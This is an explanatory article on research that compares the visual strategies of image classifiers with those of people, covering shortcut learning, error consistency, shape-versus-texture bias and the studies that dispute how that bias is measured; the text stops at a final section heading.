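# Human-aligned object recognition: making deep networks use the same visual strategies as people

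## What it means for a network to recognise objects as people do

Human-aligned object recognition is an area of computer vision research that aims to make artificial neural networks recognise objects as accurately as people do and by the same means. It draws on machine learning, psychology and neuroscience. Networks that name the object in a photograph as reliably as a person often use different parts of the picture, or properties that a person would ignore. A visual strategy consists of the parts and properties of an image that an observer uses to recognise an object, and the way the observer combines them into a decision. Human alignment is the measured agreement between a network and people on a stated task.

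DT Next's *Vision gap*, an article by researchers in visual perception, distinguishes representational alignment (whether a system organises information similarly to people) from value alignment (whether it pursues the goals its makers intended). Work on human-aligned object recognition concerns representational alignment.

### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture. The picture enters as a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel. A deep neural network passes these numbers through many layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, does some other simple arithmetic, and passes the results to the next layer. Near the end, the picture has become a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer turns that list into a probability for every possible label.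 The two designs that recur in this literature are the convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across the image, and the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer.

Training sets the network's weights. For each labelled picture, the computer calculates a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the network gives a photograph of a dog a "dog" probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it gives a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The computer then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process with more pictures. Developers keep some labelled pictures out of training as a test set, which they use to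 estimate how well the network will do on new pictures. The loss depends only on the label and the probability, so it doesn't show which part of the picture the evidence came from.

ImageNet is the standard source of labelled pictures. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), it contains over 14 million hand-labelled images in more than 20,000 categories, which follow the noun hierarchy of WordNet, a lexical database. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a yearly contest, begun in 2010, in which every team had the same task, using 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million images. The main score was top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when the CNN AlexNet won, and to 2.25% in 2017.

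In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), Kaiming He and colleagues reported the first network to make fewer errors than a trained person on this task, 4.94% against 5.1%. The human figure came from an annotator who had practised on the validation images, then labelled 1,500 test images with 13 example pictures on screen beside each category name. Many of the annotator's errors came from confusing closely related categories or forgetting that a category existed. The researchers warned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

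### Shortcut learning

Training lowers a network's loss in any way the data allow, so a network can be right for reasons no person would use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but does not carry over to more demanding conditions. Its simplest example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but dropped to guessing when the researchers moved the shapes elsewhere, because it had learned the locations. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) each separate the stars from the moons in the training images, and nothing in those images shows that shape is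 the intended rule.

The stakes are higher in medicine. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A CNN trained on images from both scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places. (The score is the probability that the network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) On images from Indiana, which were not used in training, it scored 0.815.

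The jointly trained network probably used the hospital as a shortcut. CNNs could identify which hospital system an X-ray came from in more than 99.9% of cases, and ranking images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. This information doesn't help when all the X-rays come from one system, and there the jointly trained network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

Zech and colleagues then built artificial groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in how unevenly pneumonia cases were split between the two hospital systems. A roughly tenfold imbalance raised the score on new images from those systems but not on images from Indiana. This experiment is stronger evidence than the drop to 0.815, because the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases and the team could not rule out other differences between the hospitals as a cause.

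Larger and more varied training sets have not so far removed such shortcuts. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, recognised waterbirds in 88.3% of pictures with water behind them and 70.1% of those with land, according to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022). Some shortcuts are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that networks pick up the faint traces that JPEG compression and camera settings leave in the pixels, because certain kinds of object tend to come with certain settings. To show the cause, they recompressed ImageNet, controlling how strongly each category was linked to a particular JPEG setting. The stronger the link, the better the network did on test images with the same link. On the original test images, a weak link did no noticeable harm, but a strong one lowered accuracy.

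A network can also classify many images from the background alone. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model that learned from only eight background pixels of each plant photograph reached 49% accuracy, where chance would give 2.6%.

### What there is to align

A network may resemble people in one respect and not in another, so it matters which one a study measures. The most literal is location, meaning which parts of an image affect the decision. A feature importance map shows this by indicating how much each pixel counts. Researchers can compute such a map for a network, collect one from people by asking them to mark the parts they need, and compare the two. The neural harmonizer, a training method covered later, relies on these maps, and a separate experiment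 examined how observers use the regions they highlight.

Two observers can rely on the same region of an image but use different cues within it, such as shape, texture or colour. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. A person goes by the outline and sees a cat, while standard networks label it an elephant. The Stylized-ImageNet experiments train networks on pictures of this sort.

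Observers who use the same cues may weigh them differently. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, studied this last step, from evidence to decision, with a modern version of the duck–rabbit drawing. They had an image generator produce 300 pictures from blends of the descriptions "a duck" and "a rabbit", in steps from 30% to 70% rabbit. For people and for eight ImageNet classifiers, they then fitted a curve to the share of "rabbit" answers. The curve shows the blend at which the two answers are equally likely and how steeply the answers change around that point. People switched close to the middle of the range, while the classifiers leaned towards "rabbit" and most switched more sharply. The middle is only a convention, since CLIP's text encoding defines the blend, but the difference in switching point between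 people and classifiers does not depend on where one puts the middle. Human answers may look less sharp partly because people tire.

Besides single decisions, networks can be compared with people on which objects they treat as similar. In an odd-one-out task, an observer sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. Most people shown a cat, a dog and an elephant would presumably pick the elephant. A network makes the same choice when its representations of the cat and the dog are the closest pair. Training on labels doesn't require this, since a network could name all three animals correctly even if its representation of the cat were closest to the elephant's.

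The last way to compare observers is by which images they get wrong. Two observers who are each right on 80% of images may fail on the same 20% or on quite different images. Errors, choices and response curves are all behaviour, so researchers can compare them without examining the network's internals. They can also compare people's similarity judgments and brain recordings with the network's internal representations. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) divides measures of alignment into those that use internal representations and those that use behaviour.

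### The noise ceiling and error consistency

People do not fully agree with one another, so no one should expect a network to agree with all of them. The noise ceiling is the level of agreement between people, and it indicates how well a model could be expected to predict them. If two people typically reach 0.33 on some measure and a network reaches 0.07 with people, the network has attained about a fifth of the ceiling. Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the primate visual system, divides by the ceiling in this way before it reports error consistency. The ceiling depends on whether each person is compared with another person or with the average of a group. Agreement with the average is usually higher, because averaging reduces individual noise. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), a comparison of vision models with human visual cortex, therefore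 shows a reference line for each.

Error consistency is the standard measure for shared errors. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced it in *Beyond accuracy*. It measures how far two observers err on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The correction is necessary because two accurate observers will agree on most images even if they have nothing in common. Suppose the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂. If their errors are independent, the share of images on which they are both right or both wrong will be

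expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond this level as a share of the largest possible excess:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A κ of 0 means that two observers agree no more than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same images. If each observer is right on 80% of images, chance alone gives an agreement of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the observed agreement is 0.75, then κ = (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.22. In a test of 200 images, each observer would make 40 errors, and they would share 15 of them, compared with about 8 for independent observers. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when the accuracies are equal, κ is the share of answers that one observer would have to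 copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, which is 22% in this example.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied the measure to pictures whose shape and texture belong to different objects, with 1,280 trials per observer. The table gives the average κ for several pairs. ResNet-50 is a common CNN, and CORnet-S is a network with feedback connections that led the Brain-Score ranking at the time.

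| Pair | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|
| Person and person | 0.331 |
| Person and AlexNet (2012) | 0.080 |
| Person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| Person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The networks made errors similar to one another's, but their errors barely resembled people's, and the brain-inspired design made no difference. Across sixteen CNNs, higher ImageNet accuracy came with higher consistency with people on silhouettes, but not on these pictures or on line drawings. Low consistency is good evidence that two strategies differ, but high consistency is weaker evidence that they are the same. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann give the example of two sorting programs, which can return identical lists while using entirely different procedures.

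Later work has found weaknesses in the measure. κ can be high only when the two accuracies are similar. If a person is right on 95% of images and a network on 60%, κ cannot exceed about 0.15, even when the network fails on every image the person gets wrong. People tend to be closer in accuracy to one another than to networks, so this limit explains some of the gap in published comparisons. The estimates are also noisy. When Klein and colleagues simulated observers with a known κ, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, and many human experiments have fewer per condition. They also reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 networks with people on distorted photographs, adding an interval to every score. The gap between people and networks remained, but each network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. They advise at least 1,000 trials, with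 accuracy around 75%.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used the same human data but sorted the distortions by how hard people found them. They added a stricter measure, misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers choose the same wrong label. No model came near the level of agreement between people. CNNs resembled people more than ViTs did on mildly distorted images, but less on strongly distorted ones. Models trained on images and text together, such as CLIP, did well at both levels. Anyone claiming that one type of network errs more like people than another should therefore say how difficult the images were.

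### Whether the measures agree with one another

If all these measures captured one underlying quality, a network that did well on one would tend to do well on the rest. Ahlert and colleagues tested this in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024). They gathered the scores of published networks on Brain-Score, which includes recordings from visual areas of the brain and behavioural tests. They added two measures from other sources, agreement on the odd-one-out task and the match between importance maps. They then calculated the rank correlation between each pair of measures, which is 1 if both rank the networks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

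Across 80 networks, the average correlation between the 69 measures was 0.198. Behavioural measures agreed with one another better than brain measures did, and correlations between the two groups were low and sometimes negative. The match between importance maps did not correlate significantly with any other measure. Agreement on the odd-one-out task correlated more strongly with scores for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than with the other behavioural tests, which is surprising because the task seems to concern the meaning of objects. Ahlert and colleagues conclude that human alignment probably has several dimensions, provided that each measure is sound.

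That proviso is important. Only 42 networks had scores on every measure, including the importance maps and the odd-one-out task, and most of the individual correlations were not statistically significant. Of those 42, 25 were variants of just three designs, and none was a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data and reused for many tasks) such as CLIP. Noise also matters, because two unreliable measures will correlate weakly even if they capture the same thing, and Klein and colleagues have since shown how unreliable one of the main measures can be.

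Other work provides similar but inconclusive evidence. *Only Brains Align with Brains* found that, for most brain regions, several models matched the recordings about equally well, so brain alignment scores distinguish poorly between them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared three sets of human data on where people find important features and how they use them. The three agreed better when the comparison included networks trained with the neural harmonizer, so some of the agreement between measures may come from networks trained for human alignment. None of these studies repeats the 2024 comparison with a large and varied set of recent networks. Until someone does, it is safest not to assume that a gain on one measure implies a gain on another.

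### Robustness and interpretability

Robustness means that a network keeps its accuracy when images change, and it depends greatly on the kind of change. Common corruptions are ordinary damage such as blur, noise, fog or compression. A distribution shift is a difference between the images a network was trained on and those it is used on, as with the X-rays from Indiana or a waterbird photographed on land. (Corruptions are technically a kind of distribution shift, but researchers usually test them separately.) An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network mislabels it while people still see the same object. Attackers usually make one by keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting the pixels, within a small limit, in the direction that raises the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower it.

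An adversarial example tests a network against the worst change an attacker can find, while corruptions and distribution shifts test it against changes that were not designed to fool it. A network that handles one kind of change well may still fail on another. Even within the narrow problem of image traces, Stojnić and colleagues found that adding blurred pictures to the training data made a network much less sensitive to compression and similar processing, but barely affected its sensitivity to camera settings.

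Interpretability also has more than one meaning. It can mean explaining a single decision, for example with an importance map for one photograph. Such a map might have exposed the problem with the pneumonia networks, since one clue to the hospital was a metal token visible on the scan. *Explanation alignment* scores how well a network's maps match what people expect across many decisions. But as Dalal and colleagues note, these maps show where the evidence lies, not what the network has learned to represent there.

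Interpretability can also mean that a person understands what makes a particular unit inside the network respond. *From What to How* (2025) studied CLIP's internal components in this way and found more than 220 cases of failure, including components that mixed up the two meanings of "crane", the bird and the machine. A network can be interpretable in one sense but not the other. For example, a map may cover exactly the region a person would choose even though the units behind it respond to nothing a person could name.

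Dalal and colleagues offer some evidence that understanding a network's units is also separate from whether the network behaves like a person. They tested 48,013 pairings of units in plant classifiers with simple visual descriptions of what those units respond to, and confirmed 27.4% of them. The share was no higher in networks that relied heavily on the background. The highest rate came from a dataset with moderate reliance, and the lowest from one with strong reliance. The study covers only five datasets and one method of description, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

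Researchers hope that using human-like strategies will make networks more robust and easier to understand. People recognise a cow on a beach and a cat in fog, so a network that used the same evidence should manage too, and it would rely less on shortcuts that stop working when the setting changes. Its decisions should also be easier to understand, because a person can follow and check a decision based on ears and whiskers. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in support of both claims.

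Making a network more like people does not automatically make it more robust or easier to interpret. A training method that brings a network closer to people usually also changes the data or the amount of training, and either change could improve robustness by itself. A fair test needs a comparison network that had the same extra training without the human information. Testing interpretability requires people to try to predict or explain what the network does, because a closer match between human and network maps is not enough. The human strategy is also not always desirable. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues observe that in medicine, for instance, the aim may be to do better than people, and a network limited to the evidence people use could then miss something valuable.

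## Stylized-ImageNet: training on images whose texture misleads

Researchers long assumed that CNNs recognise objects by shape, combining edges into parts and parts into whole objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this assumption and then tried to train a network that did rely on shape. Much later work on human alignment uses their test or training images, or disputes what these measure.

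Geirhos and colleagues had reason to doubt that CNNs recognize objects by shape. CNNs could still classify pictures with a scrambled overall layout, and they did badly on sketches, which keep an object's lines but lose its surface. The researchers defined texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as fur, and shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline.

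### The cue-conflict test

The cue-conflict test uses images in which shape and texture belong to different objects, such as the cat with elephant skin mentioned earlier. Ordinary photographs cannot show which cue a network relies on more, because a photographed elephant has both the shape and the skin of an elephant.

Style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the manner of another, produces these images. It relies on a trained network in which each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responds at each location. A picture's content is the pattern of these responses across locations. Its style is statistics that ignore location, such as which filters tend to respond together. To put elephant skin on a cat, a computer repeatedly adjusts the pixels of a new image until its content matches the cat photograph and its style matches a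 close-up of elephant skin.

The team began with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 texture images, three per category. For man-made objects, the texture image often showed many of them together, such as bottles side by side. All four networks in the test classified every source image correctly. The team combined the two sets into 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category did not count towards the score.

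Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise that limited further processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The score is

shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices).

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither shape nor texture. For example, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested a standard ResNet-50 in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. It assigned 11.7% of images to the shape category and 48.4% to the texture category. The other 39.9% of answers matched neither, so its shape bias is 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or about 19.5%.

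Geirhos and colleagues obtained the following scores. The last row gives the result of the retraining described below.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 81% |

When Geirhos and colleagues asked another ten people to ignore shape and click on the texture, those people still showed a substantial shape bias. The team concluded that people find it extremely hard to disregard shape. The team also acknowledged that many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise. In a control experiment that filled one object's silhouette with another object's texture, the networks preferred texture less strongly.

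### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

If texture is enough to classify most ImageNet pictures, a network trained on them may learn little else. To create Stylized-ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture once, in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. Because each picture kept its original label but took on a random style, its new texture could not help a network predict the label.

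For this they needed a faster form of style transfer. It takes each feature map X of the photograph, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and replaces it with

X′ = σₚ (X − μ) / σ + μₚ,

where μₚ and σₚ are the mean and standard deviation of the same map for the painting. A second network turns the altered maps back into a picture. The places where a filter responded most strongly are still the strongest, which preserves the layout, but the overall level and contrast now come from the painting. Because the test images came from the slower method, a network could not do well on them merely by getting used to the quirks of its training images.

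To check that local texture was no longer enough to classify the images, the team used BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that process only small patches and cannot relate distant parts of an image. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet but only 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet. A full ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on Stylized-ImageNet, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%.

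The team then compared four ways of training the same network. Corruption error, where lower is better, is an average over the 15 common corruptions in ImageNet-C, a standard test set. The detection score measures how well a system built on the network finds and outlines objects in a different dataset.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy (top-1) | Detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
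| Photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized pictures | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Geirhos and colleagues attributed these gains to shape, arguing that noise, rain and snow easily disturb a texture but leave an object's shape relatively stable. They also tested a separate set of distortions, including noise, low contrast and filtering. The network trained only on stylized pictures had never seen these distortions in training, but it beat the standard network on every type except blur and came close to human performance.

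The table supports the causal claim less well than it first seems to. The network with the 81% shape bias had a slightly worse corruption error than the standard one, doing better on noise but much worse on some kinds of blur. The large improvement came from training on a mix of stylized pictures and photographs. The 0.6-point gain in ImageNet accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the network in the last row started from a trained ImageNet network and had two further rounds of training, while the standard network had no comparable extra training.

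### How training produces the preference for texture

Hermann and colleagues tested whether CNNs are inherently biased towards texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the correct label. The fairest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, because the two cues then differ only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. CNNs can therefore learn shape readily when the labels depend on it.

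One cause of the preference for texture is that developers usually train networks on random crops of each picture, which may cover as little as 8% of its area. A small crop of a dog contains plenty of fur but rarely the whole outline. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

Changing the appearance of the training pictures had a larger effect. Hermann and colleagues altered half of them at random, adding one kind of change after another, and did not use style transfer at all:

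| Training of ResNet-50 (cumulative) | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + changes to three-quarters of the pictures | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
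| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The first two changes cost nothing in ordinary accuracy. After that, shape bias kept rising while ImageNet accuracy fell, and accuracy on sketches levelled off at around 30%. A network can thus gain much more shape bias without getting any better at recognising shapes in drawings. (A training curriculum modelled on children's visual development, the subject of the next section, is another route to a high shape bias.)

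The network's design made less difference. The brain-inspired CORnet-S had a shape bias of 20.3%. Replacing convolution with attention, which vision transformers use to combine information, hardly changed the score either.

Hermann and colleagues also found that texture-biased networks contain information about shape that they do not use. They froze a standard network and trained simple classifiers to identify the shape or the texture of each cue-conflict image from the network's internal representation. Classifiers trained on ResNet-50's last convolutional layer identified the shape in 66.2% of cases and the texture in 80.9%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Shape bias measures a network's final decisions, so it can be low even when the representation contains a good deal of information about shape.

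### Whether shape bias makes networks robust

Stylizing a training set makes texture useless as a cue, which pushes a network towards shape. It also makes the images far more varied, which could help against corruptions whatever cue the network uses. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) separated these two effects.

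They trained several small ResNets on 20 ImageNet categories, each first on one kind of picture and then on a mixture that included photographs. Edge maps, which are white lines on a black background, keep the shape and remove the texture without adding varied styles. Stylized edge maps add the style of a painting to those lines. A third kind blended stylized edge maps half and half with the original photographs, which brought natural texture back. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on undamaged photographs.

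The table gives Mummadi and colleagues' results on 100 cue-conflict images and on 15 common corruptions. They judged shape bias by the number of shape choices. The fourth column gives the shape bias calculated from their counts with the usual formula.

| Training images | Shape choices | Texture choices | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
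| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps raised shape bias from 22% to 75%, but accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly. The most robust network had the second-lowest shape bias in the table. Every network trained on stylized pictures did better on corrupted images than the two that were not. Some comparisons depend on the measure, since the edge-map network made more shape choices than the one trained on stylized photographs but had a lower ratio. Under both measures, though, more shape bias did not reliably bring more robustness. With only 100 images per network, small differences in shape bias mean little, but Mummadi and colleagues found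 the same pattern in larger networks and, for the main comparison, with 200 categories.

They concluded that stylization works as a strong form of data augmentation, adding variety to the training images, and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. Two further experiments fit this explanation. In one, styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings. In the other, the team took a network trained on ordinary photographs and used blurred images to adjust only the settings that scale and shift its feature maps. Its accuracy on blurred images rose from 43% to 77%. Evidently, its filters had already learned features that survive blur, but the network had given them little weight.

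Comparisons across many networks also count against shape bias as a general cause of robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 networks that all had the ResNet-50 design and differed only in training. Shape bias did not predict how well they coped with new conditions overall, and higher shape bias went with lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Networks with adversarial training often followed a different trend from the rest, so a study of one group alone could find a relationship that disappears in the other. (Whether shape benchmarks predict resistance to adversarial examples is a separate question, which belongs with adversarial training.)

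According to *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024), networks with a higher shape bias usually did better when the style of the images changed but worse when the images contained noise. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared a standard CNN with one made more shape-biased by filters that cover a wider area. The more shape-biased network's accuracy was 3.1 percentage points higher on sketches and 2.1 points higher on silhouettes, but on dog breeds it was 45.0%, compared with 71.5% for the standard network. Many breeds have similar outlines, so coat texture is often better evidence.

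### Removing one cue at a time

The studies above mostly accepted the cue-conflict test and disputed what followed from it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, questioned the test itself. Their general point is that a preference in a conflict does not show what a network relies on in ordinary pictures. A cue may win because it is more conspicuous, even if the network could do without it. They added three objections to the way the test works:

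- The texture in a cue-conflict image is not only texture. Colour and pieces of contour from the source picture come along with it.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. CNNs add up evidence from all over the image, so the texture category has more area in its favour.
- People answered by clicking on icons, which were silhouettes. When they were unsure, the icons may have nudged them towards shape.

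Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs, rather than making cues conflict, and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. To remove global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape, such as the contours of an eye or a wheel. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while keeping edges fairly sharp. To remove colour, they converted the pictures to greyscale.

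The test used 50 pictures from each of the same 16 categories. Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any picture, again for a fifth of a second. They chose from a grid of written category names and could also click "not clear". The table shows the share of accuracy each observer retained.

| Observer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
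|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP (ViT version) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffling small pieces of the image hurt the standard ResNet-50 more than smoothing the texture away did, even though each piece keeps its texture. A network that relied mainly on texture would have shown the reverse, so Burgert and colleagues concluded that standard CNNs depend on local shape. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, so the rise from 28% to 62% comes from training, which agrees with what Hermann and colleagues found. CLIP was closest to people.

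The choice of pictures and the small number of categories limit what we can conclude from these results. The researchers mostly selected the pictures on which a ResNet-50 was most confident, adding others by hand where there were too few. Such pictures probably contain several strong cues, so a network may lose one and still give the right answer. The same team also ran a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. A ResNet-50 retained on average 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape, and local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the categories. The ranking therefore holds across more categories, but removing texture reduces accuracy much more than the 80% figure suggests. The wider test is also harder, because the network must distinguish 1,000 categories instead of 16.

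The manipulations also differed in strength. By the team's measurements, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Comparing the two losses therefore overstates how much more the network depends on shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce a cue but don't eliminate it, and that shuffling creates artificial block edges, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. They report similar patterns with other ways of weakening each cue.

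The gap between people and networks depends partly on scoring. A network's answer counted only if it gave the category a probability above 0.5, whereas people just picked a category. When the team instead accepted the network's most probable category, the score without local shape rose from 28% to 36% for the standard ResNet-50 and from 65% to 75% for ConvNeXtV2, which is nearly the human level. Scoring could therefore explain the remaining gap between people and the best recent networks, but the gap for the standard network is too large to explain this way.

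Burgert and colleagues repeated the procedure on other kinds of image. Networks trained on medical images were more sensitive to the loss of colour, and networks trained on aerial and satellite images were more sensitive to the loss of texture. The features a network relies on therefore vary with its task, as the result on dog breeds suggests.

### REFINED-BIAS: cleaner cues and separate scores

Another way to repair the test is to keep comparing shape with texture but use better images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, with a benchmark called REFINED-BIAS. They first asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture category in each of the original cue-conflict images. The participants correctly named 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures.

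This casts some doubt on the human score of 95.9%. People may choose shape partly because they cannot tell what the texture is. This may also explain why people kept choosing shape after Geirhos and colleagues told them to choose texture.

Kim and colleagues also object to the formula. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a shape bias of 80%, and so does a network that identifies 80% and 20%, although the second makes far better use of both cues. Shape bias can even rise because a network gets worse at recognising texture. Another problem is that the test considers only a few permitted categories. When standard CNNs could choose from every ImageNet category, their top answer matched the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%, on average. With restricted categories, the figures for the same networks and images were 20% and 30%. Shape bias calculated from these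 averages would be 16% in the first case and 40% in the second.

REFINED-BIAS presents shape and texture in separate images. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry and cheetah, with 300 images each. A shape image shows only the object's contours, in white on black. A texture image consists of patches taken from inside the object and rearranged so that no contour remains. People then inspected the images and discarded the bad ones.

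An image's score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct category in the network's full list of answers, so it is 1 if the correct category ranks first, 1/2 if second, and 1/100 if hundredth. The average over all shape images is the network's shape sensitivity, and the average over all texture images is its texture sensitivity. For example, if the correct category ranks first, second and fourth on three shape images, shape sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58. Dividing one sensitivity by the sum of the two gives a preference similar to shape bias, but the separate scores are still available.

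People agreed with each other much more closely on the new images. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, which is read like error consistency but covers many people at once and compares their answers, not only whether those answers are right.

| Benchmark | Agreement on shape | Agreement on texture | Human accuracy on shape | Human accuracy on texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict test | 0.73 | 0.29 | 78% | 42% |
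| REFINED-BIAS | 0.98 | 0.80 | 99% | 87% |

Part of the improvement comes from choosing categories with a distinctive shape or texture. An aeroplane has no distinctive surface pattern, so no image-making method could have produced a clear aeroplane texture.

On these images, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly even, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those more sensitive to shape had higher ImageNet accuracy, and so did those more sensitive to texture. This may help resolve a contradiction in earlier work. Hermann and colleagues found that more accurate network designs have a higher shape bias, while Gavrikov and Keuper, who compared networks of the same design, found that more accurate networks have a lower one. Kim and colleagues reproduced both results with the cue-conflict images. With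 their own images, more accurate networks had a stronger shape preference in both comparisons.

REFINED-BIAS does not measure which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, because it never presents them together. An even score means that ResNet-50 can use either cue alone, but it could still prefer texture when the two conflict. The shape and texture halves also use different categories, so a score depends partly on how well a network recognises particular objects, such as hourglasses or strawberries. Kim and colleagues validated the benchmark by checking that training methods designed to promote shape raise its shape score, and they criticise the method of Burgert and colleagues for failing this check. The check relies on those training methods working as intended, which a benchmark should help to test. It also included only three networks with explicit shape training.

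### What remains of the texture-bias claim

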